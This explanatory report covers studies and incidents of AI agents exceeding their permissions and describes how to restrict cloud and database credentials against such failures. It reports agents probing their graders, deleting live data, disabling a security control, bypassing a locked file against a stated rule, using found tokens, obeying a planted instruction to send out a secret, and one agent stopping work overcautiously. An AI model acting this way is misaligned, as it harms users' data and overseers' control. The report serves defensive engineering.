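None of these tests involved running a company's servers. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model full administrator rights and 12 infrastructure jobs, such as recovering a database or repairing a storage cluster. A language model then reviewed the 16,511 recorded commands and flagged 27. In 22 of these, the agent was probing the program that would grade it. Another 3 were destructive, and 2 switched off a security control. One agent deleted live data from a database replica, and another wiped a machine to force it to rejoin its cluster.

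Five dangerous commands in 515 logged trials is a low rate for agents with unlimited rights, but Gao and colleagues caution that an unflagged command is not necessarily safe. Their other checks support this. In at least one attempt each, 13 of the 18 combinations opened a database before saving its log of recent changes, which can discard information that the recovery needs. The command looks like harmless diagnosis, and a reviewer looking for unsafe intent would find none.

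### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still use more power than the job requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers three ordinary tools and three with higher privileges, and any of the six can complete the task. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which skips that system's checks. The benchmark counts a failure if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

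Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest failure rates.

Agents mostly chose powerful tools after an ordinary tool had failed. The simulation made ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. The PocketOS agent was also doing routine work until it ran into a credential mismatch. A company that tests its agent only on working systems will therefore underestimate how often the agent chooses tools with more power than it needs.

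Training a model to refuse harmful requests did little to stop it from choosing high-privilege tools unnecessarily. After one such training run, Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary high-privilege choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege choices worked much better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. A developer's general safety results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model will choose the narrower of two permitted tools.

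Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege but left open whether agents would respond to a price on each permission. In October 2026, they tested a simple version of the idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They repeated ToolPrivBench on eight models and labelled each tool with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The experiment did not charge agents for choosing high-cost tools or prevent them from doing so.

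The labels reduced the benchmark's failure rate by up to 19.3 percentage points. For most models, though, the agent still used a powerful tool after trying each ordinary one once. The benchmark does not count that as a failure, even though each ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Qwen3.5-397B, which had the 19.3-point drop, completed 18.8% of scenarios using only ordinary tools before the labels were added and 21.5% afterward. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege raised this to 51.1%. Labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce failures on any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. Parkinson and colleagues recommend the labels as a low-overhead addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

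In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool too early, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks under the default prompt. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and stopped to report them. This is excellent behaviour on a production database, but a developer who wants the agent to retry after a dropped connection has a reason to switch to a less cautious model.

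### What happens in real work

Benchmarks tempt agents to overstep, so the rates they report may be far from those in everyday use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted and the developer objected. After a second check, 16,118 episodes remained. The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.33% of these episodes and went beyond the scope of the request in 10.20%.

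Serious harm was rare. About nine in ten episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes (0.07%), or one for every 1,870 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of the eleven involved an agent crossing an explicit boundary, for example by rewriting a repository's history and deleting uncommitted work. Almost half of them affected systems outside the project.

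The 0.07% figure is rough. The language model's severity ratings matched experts' only 64% of the time on a sample both had labelled, and a few wrong labels would considerably change a count of eleven. The sessions came from developers who had published their logs, and the method misses any problem a developer did not notice or complain about. The agents were also supervised. In 91.49% of the cases where the log showed a problem being resolved, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected, and an agent working overnight would not have a developer present to do so.

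### How much an instruction changes

Instructions change what agents attempt, sometimes considerably. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 of their early scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the statement, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the statement and 15.8% without it. However, when Qu and colleagues varied other features of the scenarios at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A clear statement of scope is worth writing, but its effect in practice is probably smaller than the first comparison suggests.

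Lim and Neo repeated their locked-file test with an added project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Without the rule, an agent could reasonably mistake the lock for a fault. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the lock in any trial, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100. In one of those 13 trials, Kimi K3 described the rule in its reasoning as "a hard constraint from the project" and then looked for a way to work around it.

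*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of an instruction with an enforced limit. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code before running the experiment. Three coding agents worked in small repositories with their permission prompts off. Each repository contained one of four temptations: a forbidden route around a refused request, a destructive shortcut with a powerful token nearby, a planted instruction to send a secret token to another address, or a recommendation to install an invented software package. Some runs had no rules file, some had one with a rule about the temptation, and some had a neutral file of similar length.

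For the first three temptations, a gate stood between the agent and a simulated service. Without using a language model, it compared each request with a fixed list, then blocked and logged the forbidden ones.

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate blocked all 11 of their requests. All five runs used the same agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In one, the agent had the rules file and still sent seven requests to a destructive address. In its final message, it acknowledged that the rules required a second person's confirmation.

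These numbers don't establish whether the rules file worked. Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the file, both behind the gate and with no gate. Because of a script error, these runs took place only behind the gate for the three temptations that had one, so it is unknown how often the agents would have succeeded without it. Each temptation also had only 15 runs per condition, fewer than the 20 the plan required for a verdict, so none of the hypotheses about boundaries received one. A difference between 3 and 2 attempts could easily be chance.

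Without the gate, the same kinds of forbidden request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs with the neutral file, though the service refused them in three of those seven. Another result is weak evidence that the rules helped. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found. In five runs with a rule against using credentials it had not received for the task, no such token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt.

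The gate's perfect record is less impressive because Dhuri knew every boundary in advance and could put it on the list. A real company can list "delete a production volume" but not every way an agent might do harm. The list does work the same way for every agent, unlike the rules file. One line in that file asked for a safeguard against repeated payments and similar requests. Codex CLI applied it to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents in that part of the experiment read the same line, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

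### The case for relying on better models

There is good evidence that newer models overstep far less, so someone could accept all these results and still think that enforced limits are a temporary fix. In Dhuri's experiment, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol made no forbidden request in 60 runs behind the gate. In ToolPrivBench, the weakest small model made unnecessary high-privilege choices many times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026. Restraint also covers cases that nobody has listed, including bad choices among actions the agent's permissions allow.

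The objection is probably right that the rate of attempts is falling, but it overstates the drop. Zero attempts in 60 independent runs would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, and these runs were not independent because they reused the same 15 repositories. The same GPT-6.1 Sol agent did cross two boundaries in runs without a gate, once by sending the secret token to the planted address and once by adding the invented package to a project's dependencies. Progress is also uneven. Objections became rarer overall, but a growing share of them concerned broken constraints, the kind of failure that matters most for a rule such as "do not touch production".

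The evidence in developers' own system cards is also mixed. According to the passages that Lim and Neo quote, Anthropic found "rare instances" in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions to reach a user's goal. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Moonshot reported "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, which it suspected came from training on long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI both found their cases by monitoring real internal use. The quoted passages describe incidents, not rates, so they don't establish how common destructive actions are. They do show that recent, capable models still cross boundaries on their users' behalf.

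### A hypothetical loss calculation

The effect of a lower rate of attempts also depends on the number of sessions. The following calculation uses only invented inputs to show how the factors combine. Suppose a large company's developers start 200,000 agent sessions a year.

```
Sessions in a year                              200,000
× chance of an unwanted destructive attempt     1 in 1,000  →  200 attempts
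× chance that the credential permits it         1 in 2      →  100 permitted
× chance that approval misses it                1 in 5      →   20 deletions
× chance that the loss is permanent             1 in 10     →    2 permanent losses
```

Changing one or two inputs gives:

| Hypothetical change | Permanent losses a year |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The model makes a tenth as many attempts | 0.2 |
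| The model makes a tenth as many attempts, but the company runs ten times as many sessions | 2 |
| The credential permits 1 in 100 attempts instead of 1 in 2 | 0.04 |
| The model makes a tenth as many attempts and the credential permits 1 in 100 | 0.004 |

In this calculation, better models reduce losses as much as any other improvement of the same size does. But a company that trusts its model more will probably give it more work, which can cancel the gain. At the starting values, a small company with 5,000 sessions a year would expect one permanent loss every twenty years, a risk it might reasonably ignore. Ten thousand such companies would expect 500 losses a year, so an infrastructure provider that serves them all cannot treat the risk as remote.

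The multiplication is exact only if each chance is conditional on everything before it. For example, the chance that approval misses an action must be calculated over destructive attempts that the credential permits, not over all requests. Using averages would be safe if the factors were independent, but there are several reasons to think they are not.

An agent that is denied access may look for a stronger credential, so such attempts will be more common where one is accessible. Narrowing the agent's own token can even make it search more if it can reach another one.

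Approval can fail when a request is ambiguous, because the reviewer, human or automated, may misread it in the same way as the agent. Anthropic's automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

The credential also affects whether a loss is permanent, because a token that can delete a volume may also be able to delete its backups. If that raised the last probability in the example from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, the company would expect ten permanent losses a year instead of two. Problems also cluster in time. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of another, compared with 34% otherwise. A company that multiplies average rates will therefore tend to underestimate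 its risk, especially in projects where a powerful token, an ambiguous request and a reachable backup occur together.

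## Limiting a platform token by operation, resource and time

How often a credential permits a destructive attempt depends partly on the limits the infrastructure provider offers. A control-plane request names an operation, such as "delete", and a resource, such as one volume, and arrives at a particular time. A provider can limit a token by each of these, but limiting one does not restrict the other two.

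Let O, R and T be the operations, resources and times for which a token is valid. The provider should accept a request for operation o on resource r at time t only if:

o ∈ O and r ∈ R and t ∈ T

Suppose a token allows 20 operations on each of 100 volumes, or 2,000 combinations of operation and volume. Restricting it to one volume removes 1,980 of them, but if that volume holds the production database and deletion is one of the 20 operations, the token can still destroy the most important data. Restricting the token to read operations instead would let it read all 100 volumes but delete none.

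### Railway's four kinds of token

Railway distinguishes its tokens mainly by which resources they can access. Railway's *Public API* describes what each type can access, and *Login & Tokens* gives the lifetime of OAuth tokens.

| Token | Resources | Operations | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Whatever the user may do | None listed |
| Workspace | Every project in one workspace | Equivalent to an admin's | None listed |
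| Project | One environment in one project | No published list | None listed |
| OAuth | Workspaces or projects the user selects | Viewer, member or admin level | One hour |

Some Railway customers can restrict which projects each person sees, but those restrictions do not apply to a workspace token because it acts as the workspace itself. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to share a workspace token only with people they would make admins.

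In September 2026, 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that Railway's project tokens could create and delete volumes but not rename them. By this account, a rename request carries only the volume's identifier, so Railway has no environment to compare with the token's scope and refuses the request. In *use railway api to create service in project?*, pksunkara similarly explained that a project token cannot create a service because a service belongs to all of a project's environments. By both explanations, the limits depend on where an operation takes effect rather than how much damage it can do, so a project token can look like the careful choice and still be able to delete a volume.

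Railway's documentation defines a project token only by its project and environment. In August 2026, outbreakca asked in *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations* which configuration changes such a token could make and where Railway documented this. The same month, dimau wanted a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data, as described in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The accepted answer was that Railway had none, and it suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which is not an enforced limit.

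Abdelwahab of Railway wrote of the PocketOS incident that "the right scope existed", and a project token for staging would have protected production. But PocketOS wanted to manage custom domains, which are mostly a production matter, and the narrowest ordinary token for that would have been a project token for production. If 0xsikipon is right, that token could have deleted the production volume too. The agent would only have had to use the header for project tokens.

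OAuth tokens limit operations. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 could create services through the API but not delete them. A Railway employee replied that the token must have come from OAuth, because OAuth tokens go through a scope check and need an admin-level scope to delete. Personal API tokens bypass that check. A member-level OAuth token is therefore the only one of the four with some limit on each of operations, resources and time, although its operations come in only three bundles, as Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* shows.

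Customers can also limit operations indirectly because a token has the same access as its user, as the reply to mariocodesforfun noted. Railway's *Feedback* describes a Member role that can configure services but cannot delete services, volumes or projects. A company could create a separate Railway user with that role and make the agent's token from that user's account. The token should then fail to delete a volume, though the company would need to check this. It would still allow far more than managing domains requires. Members can also manage variables, which often include the database password.

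### How AWS combines several limits

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a much larger provider, lets companies put several limits on the same request. By default AWS refuses everything, except to the account's root user, and a policy has to allow each request. For an agent working in a temporary session, up to four policies matter:

- The identity policy grants permissions to a user or role.
- The permissions boundary sets the most that the identity policy can grant.
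- The session policy narrows one temporary session, so a company can fit it to a single task without creating a new role.
- The organisation's service control policy sets the most that anyone in an account can do.

Each of these can also contain an explicit denial, which overrides every allowance. Leaving out any limit that the company has not set, the rule is:

```
effective permissions =
    (identity ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ organisation) − explicit denials
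```

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* uses a user named Shirley Rodriguez to illustrate the intersection. Her boundary allows every operation in three services, for storage, monitoring and servers, while her identity policy allows only creating users. The two policies have no operation in common, so Shirley can do nothing. A boundary grants no permissions, so even a broad boundary on an agent's role doesn't by itself let the agent do anything.

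The main exception is the resource policy, which a company attaches to a resource, such as a storage bucket, to state who may use it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, permission from either a resource policy or an identity policy is usually enough. For encryption keys and roles, however, the resource's own policy must allow the access. AWS (2025) adds that a resource policy that directly names a user or a temporary session grants access even if the boundary or session policy does not allow the operation. If the resource policy names the role instead, the boundary and session policy still limit that access.

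In AWS's example, an employee called Nikhil has a permissions boundary that does not mention the service that stores secrets. He can still read a secret if somebody attaches a policy to it that allows him to. A similar policy on the company's logs bucket would not give him access, because his boundary explicitly denies access to that bucket. Leaving an operation out of a boundary is therefore weaker than denying it, so a company that never wants its agents to delete backups should explicitly deny that operation.

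According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these policies do not affect the organisation's management account, the special roles that AWS's own services use, or outsiders who have access through a resource policy. They therefore do not limit an agent that has credentials in the management account.

AWS also lets policies treat agents differently from people who share the same role. In March 2026, AWS described labels that its managed MCP servers, which connect agents to AWS, add to every request they pass on. A policy can deny deletions in labeled requests while allowing the same person to delete from the console. An agent with a shell and the same credentials can avoid this restriction by sending its request directly, without the label. AWS notes that MCP servers that customers run themselves do not add the labels automatically.

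### Two providers with finer tokens

Cloudflare, which manages domain records and network security for websites, builds each token's policy from a principal, a role and a scope. *Securing non-human identities* (Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley) explains that the role determines which operations are allowed and the scope determines where they apply. The scope can be the whole account, one zone (roughly one domain name with its settings) or, for some security products, a single resource. A customer can therefore limit operations and resources independently, which Railway's project tokens do not allow. Cloudflare still has an older type of key with full access to a user's account, so the finer tokens protect only the customers who choose them.

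DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, divides operations even more finely. Its *Scopes for API Tokens* lists separate scopes for reading, creating, updating and deleting domains, and another for deleting storage volumes. A token for PocketOS's purpose could have had `domain:create` and `domain:delete` without `block_storage:delete`. But the scopes apply to types of resource rather than to a particular domain or volume, which is the reverse of Railway's project tokens. A token allowed to delete an old test volume could therefore also delete the production volume.

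A DigitalOcean token created with the "Full Access" option can become broader without anyone editing it, because its scope expands to include new API operations as DigitalOcean adds them.

### A narrower token for PocketOS

Crane made the PocketOS token to add and remove custom domains. A policy for that job could look like this. The format is invented, and Railway does not offer it:

```
{
  "name":    "pocketos-domains",
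  "expires": "1 hour after issue",
  "allow": [
    { "operations": ["list domains", "check availability",
                     "read domain status", "add custom domain"],
      "resource":   "production / web service" },
    { "operations": ["delete custom domain"],
      "resource":   "production / web service / any custom domain" }
  ],
  "deny": [
    { "operations": ["delete volume", "delete backup",
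                     "create token", "edit policy"],
      "resource":   "anything" }
  ]
}
```

If the provider refuses whatever a policy does not allow, the "deny" part has no effect unless someone later attaches a second policy that grants more.

To count what the token permits, suppose PocketOS had eight services, four in production and four in staging, with one volume in each environment. Suppose too that it had 20 custom domains, all on the production web service. Railway's *Manage Domains with the Public API* and Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* list the operations. Ignoring the ones that only read data and the free web addresses that Railway supplies, and counting backups with their volume, an account token allows:

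```
On a service:        add custom domain, create volume
                     2 operations × 8 services   = 16
On a custom domain:  update, delete
                     2 operations × 20 domains   = 40
On a volume:         rename, change mount path, delete, back up,
                     restore backup, lock backup, delete backup
                     7 operations × 2 volumes    = 14

Total  = 70 pairs
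```

Other tokens would compare as follows. The project token's row is based on 0xsikipon's report that the token cannot rename volumes, and on the assumption that it can do everything else on the list within production.

| Token | Pairs affecting domains | Pairs affecting volumes | Total | Can delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 48 | 22 | 70 | Yes |
| Project, for production | 44 | 10 | 54 | Yes |
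| All domain operations, anywhere in the account | 48 | 0 | 48 | No |
| The policy above | 21 | 0 | 21 | No |

The totals understate the reach of the account token, which also covers projects, deployments, variables and database passwords. They are also a poor measure of danger. Moving from the account token to the project token removes 16 pairs but keeps the one that allowed PocketOS's data to be deleted. Replacing the project token with one for domain operations across the account removes only six more from the total, but it eliminates volume deletion. A company checking a token should look for the most dangerous pairs that remain before counting them all.

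Under the last policy, the agent's request would have passed authentication but failed authorisation, because the allowed operations do not include deleting a volume.

### What the narrower token could still do

Of the 21 remaining pairs, 20 are deletions of working domains. Deleting one destroys no bookings, but it makes the service unreachable at that address. According to Railway's instructions, a newly added domain returns an error until its owner adds a verification record, and changes to domain records can take up to 72 hours to spread worldwide. The outage may be short if the old records still work, but customers could lose access for days if someone has to change them.

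PocketOS could leave deletion out of the token and remove old domains by hand in the dashboard, which would reduce the 21 pairs to one. That would suit a company that adds domains often and rarely removes them. Alternatively, the provider could allow deletion only until a domain's records are in place. The agent could then undo a mistaken addition but could not take down a working address.

The "deny" part includes the two administrative operations because either could undo the other restrictions. A token that can create other tokens can create one that deletes volumes, and a token that can edit its own policy can give itself permission to delete them. Either token has as much authority as an account token, however few permissions it lists. DigitalOcean lists the right to modify tokens as a separate permission, *tokens:update*, so a customer can withhold it.

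Sometimes a company does want to delegate this kind of administration, and AWS's documentation on boundaries includes an example. An administrator, María, wants a colleague, Zhang, to create users who cannot access the logs or one production server. María's policies let Zhang create a user only if that user receives a boundary she specifies. Zhang forgets the boundary on the first attempt, and AWS refuses the request. Zhang also cannot edit the boundary or remove it from anyone.

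Even so, Zhang can create a user who can read storage that Zhang cannot, and AWS says that María is effectively trusting him with that storage. Zhang can also create access keys for any existing user except María. If the account had a second administrator, Zhang could create a key for that administrator and use it to escape every limit, a risk AWS does not spell out. An agent with Zhang's permissions could do the same, and could discover this route while trying to get past an error.

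### What a short lifetime achieves

Limiting a token's lifetime helps most when people leak or forget the token. The PocketOS token seems to have been one of these, since the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. If the token had expired an hour after Crane last needed it, it probably would not have worked when the agent found it. If PocketOS changed its domains once a month and issued a one-hour token each time, a working token would exist for about one hour in every 730.

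An expiry time does not prevent mistakes made while a token is valid. The temporary sessions described in AWS's *AssumeRole* last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, with a default of one hour. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, one-hundredth of the shortest session. An agent given a broad token for a legitimate task can therefore do all its damage in the first minute.

Access can also last longer than a token's short lifetime suggests. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, but an application can ask for a refresh token, a second credential that lets it obtain new access tokens without involving the user. Each new refresh token is valid for a year from issue, so anyone who copies the application's stored credentials may keep access for much longer than an hour. A long-lived credential is hard to avoid for a program that manages domains every day, and a later section discusses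 who holds it.

Revoking a token, which means cancelling it before it expires, has limits too. In its guide for agents, Railway says that deleting an API token takes effect immediately, but that an OAuth access token already in use can keep working for up to an hour after the user withdraws consent. Cloudflare automatically revokes its tokens when the code-hosting site GitHub finds them in a public repository. That would not have helped PocketOS, whose token was in one of its own files and, as far as anyone has reported, never leaked publicly.

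### Testing a token in both directions

A company that writes a narrow policy still has to find out whether the provider enforces it as expected. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, includes a checklist for "both directions of the capability boundary", which a configuration passes only if every row holds. For the domain token, the rows could be:

| Request | Expected result |
|---|---|
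| Add a test domain to the production web service | Succeeds |
| Delete that test domain | Succeeds |
| Add a domain to a different production service | Refused |
| Delete a throwaway volume in production | Refused |
| Delete a backup of the throwaway volume | Refused |
| Create a new token | Refused |
| Add a test domain after the token has expired | Refused |

Each refused request should differ from a permitted one in as few respects as possible, so that the tester knows which limit caused the refusal. The volume must be disposable, since a faulty limit will let the test delete it. It should also be in production. If it were in staging, the platform would refuse the deletion because the project token only covers production, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the token cannot delete volumes.

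The tests for success catch policies that are too strict for the work to proceed. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) gives an example policy that denies a user access to every storage bucket with "log" in its name. This protects the logs, but it would also block a bucket called "catalogue". Someone who is refused access during real work may turn to a broader credential.

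A test of a token's limits can also give a false result. When Railway's API refuses a request, it returns HTTP status 200, which normally means success, and puts "Not Authorized" in a list of errors inside the response. A script that checks only the status would record a refused domain change as working. The error code in that list can't confirm a refusal either, because Railway uses the same code for unexpected server faults. The safest test is to check afterwards whether the domain exists or the volume is still there.

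Providers change their systems, so a company should repeat the tests. AWS warns that policies written to block its MCP server using certain older action names no longer work, and that customers must rewrite them with the newer labels. A company that tested such a policy only when it was written would believe it was still protected.

### Will people choose the narrow token?

Fine-grained scopes take a lot of work, and a busy developer may well choose the broad token. Railway's own descriptions of its token page support this objection. In January 2026, three months before the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) wrote that customers connecting another product had to find their settings, create a token with the right scope, copy it across and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". Abdelwahab described the same problem in April, after it had contributed to a loss, saying that the easiest path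 produced more access than the work required.

According to Railway's documentation, a customer creates an account token by selecting "No workspace". This label may make things worse, because it sounds like the option with the least access but is the one with the most.

Besides saving effort, people also use broad tokens because narrower ones lack an operation they need. 0xsikipon wanted to use a project token for automated changes, but found that renaming a volume required a workspace or account token. When a narrow token lacks one harmless operation, even a careful customer has to switch to a broad token that allows destructive operations too. On AWS, the difficulty is writing the policies. María's arrangement for one colleague takes three policies that name more than forty operations, and a small company without a security specialist is unlikely to write them correctly.

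The objection holds when customers have to design their own scopes. But a provider knows which jobs its customers commonly do, and could offer ready-made scopes such as "manage domains" or "deploy a new version". Picking one would take no longer than picking an account token. OAuth already works somewhat like this, because the application's developer chooses the scopes once and each customer only approves them. Railway announced OAuth as its remedy in January, but a developer can still request too much access and a customer can approve the request without reading it.

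Providers could get much of the benefit from a smaller change. New tokens could read and make other changes, but not delete volumes, databases or backups unless the customer ticked a separate box. With that rule, the default token would have been fairly safe for PocketOS. Nobody has published figures on how many customers would tick the box. Some would, especially after a refused deletion had interrupted their work, but they would have to ask for permission to delete, which Crane never did.

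## Keeping production apart from staging

An agent repairing a staging system may have good reason to delete a volume there, so a token that cannot delete anything would hinder the repair. It is better to let the agent delete freely in staging and give it no credentials that work in production. This requires an environment boundary, which means that no credential available in one environment works in the other.

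There is a boundary between staging and production if no credential that an agent working in staging can obtain, including any it might find in files, works on a production resource. PocketOS had no such boundary. Its agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but the token it had found worked on the whole account.

A label only identifies a system to people and programs. Examples are the name "staging-db" and the line in a settings file that specifies which database to use. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes an agent that dropped 87 tables after being asked to change one field. The settings file pointed at production, and the database tool did not check. Madden works for Prisma, which made some of the older tools the article criticises and sells a rival to them.

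Separating environments can restrict some credentials but not others. Railway's environments keep a project token for staging out of production, but they don't restrict an account token.

### From names to separate accounts

These are the common ways to separate environments, from weakest to strongest:

| Separation | What can still cross it |
|---|---|
| Different names within one database | Any credential that can write to the database |
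| Separate databases on one server | The server administrator's password, or a control-plane token that can delete the server's volume |
| Separate projects in one provider account | An account-wide token |
| Separate accounts, credentials and networks | A production credential that someone has left in staging, or a pipeline that serves both |

Separate databases on one server offer less protection than they seem to. In PostgreSQL, for example, user accounts belong to the whole server, and by default each can connect to every database on it.

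Separate networks can limit where a database password works. If the production database accepts connections only from production servers, its password is useless on a developer's laptop. But infrastructure providers usually make their control planes reachable from the public internet, so a private network around PocketOS's database would not have blocked the request that deleted its volume.

Separate staging and production accounts don't protect production if the agent runs on a laptop that holds credentials for both. This is common in small companies, where the person who writes the code also manages the live system. The agent then needs its own machine, or at least an isolated workspace with no production credentials.

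### Permissions inside PostgreSQL

Some work does require access to the production database, where the database's own permissions limit what an agent can do. PostgreSQL grants these permissions to roles, which are its user accounts and groups. `SELECT` lets a role read rows. `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` let it add, change and remove them, and `TRUNCATE` lets it empty a table in one command.

According to Crunchy Data's *5.8. Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL 17 manual, the right to change a table's structure or drop (delete) the table comes with owning it, and nobody can grant or revoke that right separately. Members of the owning role inherit it. The owner is normally the role that created the table, so if an application creates its own tables when it first starts, anyone with the application's password can drop them.

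A company can avoid this by having a separate role create and own everything:

```
CREATE ROLE reader   LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE app      LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE migrator LOGIN;

CREATE SCHEMA rentals AUTHORIZATION migrator;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA rentals TO reader, app;

ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE migrator IN SCHEMA rentals
  GRANT SELECT ON TABLES TO reader;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE migrator IN SCHEMA rentals
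  GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON TABLES TO app;
```

The last two commands apply to tables that `migrator` creates afterwards. The reader can look at bookings, the application can change them, and only the migration role can alter or drop the table that holds them. An agent could hold these roles as follows:

| Role | Disposable copy | Shared staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes | Yes | For diagnosis, without personal data |
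| Application | Yes | Yes, for tests | No, only the running application |
| Migration | Yes | Only during a migration task | No, only the deployment pipeline |

The agent shouldn't hold the application role in production because that role can delete every row in the bookings table, even though it cannot drop the table. Prisma 8, the version Madden describes, can refuse a `DELETE` command without a `WHERE` clause. That check covers only queries that go through Prisma, and Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with the password from connecting directly to the database.

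Read access is enough for much production work. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher et al., October 2026) announced a Supabase tool that lets agents run read-only queries on a project's logs to look for errors. Reading can still compromise privacy, since whatever the agent reads usually goes to the model developer's servers as part of the conversation. To withhold names and addresses, a company can limit the agent's PostgreSQL role to other columns.

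### Disposable copies

The safest place for an agent to hold the migration role is a database that exists only for its task. Giving an agent its own database is not unusual, since agents already create 60% of new databases at Supabase, a PostgreSQL host (Knight, 2026, *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*). Providers can also clean up afterwards. For example, Prisma removes preview environments that have been idle for 48 hours, unless the customer pins them (Prisma, 2026).

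Making a copy of the database for the agent can require a dangerous credential. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations*, recommends a rules file that tells the agent always to create an isolated branch, a separate copy of the database, before it generates or applies a migration. This is good practice, but the rule is only an instruction, so an agent whose credential also works on the main database can still skip the branch or delete the wrong one. A small service outside the agent's control should create the copy and give the agent a password that works only on that copy.

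A copy of production also contains real people's data. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes a program that restores a full copy of a course platform's database every night and checks it by counting the rows in the `email` table. Grigorev built the program to test backups, and keeping the latest copy makes sense for that. But an agent with the same copy would have every student's records, and most programming tasks need none of them.

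A company can use invented data instead, or mask the real data by replacing names and other identifying details. Either may remove the problem the agent needs to find. Suppose a migration requires every customer to have a different email address, but two old accounts share one. If the invented data has no shared addresses, the migration will succeed in staging and then fail in production.

One compromise is to have a program test the migration on a full copy of the production database and tell the agent only the result. In July 2026, Prisma planned a service that would copy the database, apply the migration to the copy and report success or failure with diagnostics. The diagnostics need masking too, because PostgreSQL's error message for a duplicate email address normally includes the address.

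### How a small edit becomes a deletion

Infrastructure-as-code tools let a company describe its servers, databases and networks in text files. The best known, HashiCorp's Terraform, keeps a state file that records which real resource corresponds to each entry in the text. Its `plan` command lists the changes needed to make the infrastructure match the text, and its `apply` command carries them out.

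Suppose an agent tidying the files gives a database entry a clearer name:

```
Before:  resource "aws_db_instance" "main"     { ... }
After:   resource "aws_db_instance" "bookings" { ... }

Plan:    destroy aws_db_instance.main
         create  aws_db_instance.bookings
```

When a database resource is renamed in Terraform code, Terraform by default plans to destroy the existing database and create a new, empty one, according to HashiCorp's *Refactor modules*. OpenTofu's *Refactoring* describes the same default in OpenTofu, an open-source relative of Terraform. Adding a `moved` block prevents this by stating that the old and new names refer to the same resource. If an agent later removes the block because it looks unnecessary, any installation that has not yet applied the rename will plan to delete its database.

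Schema-migration tools, which change a database's structure to match a description in the code, can also delete data by mistake. If a developer renames the column `licence` to `licence_number`, a tool that compares only the old and new descriptions may drop the old column and add an empty new one. Some tools have a faster command for development, such as `prisma db push`, that updates the database directly. Madden warns that agents may run these commands on production, where they can delete any data that no longer fits the description. When Prisma detects an agent, it now blocks its most destructive commands until a person consents. In July, it extended this check to `db push` when used with the option to accept data loss.

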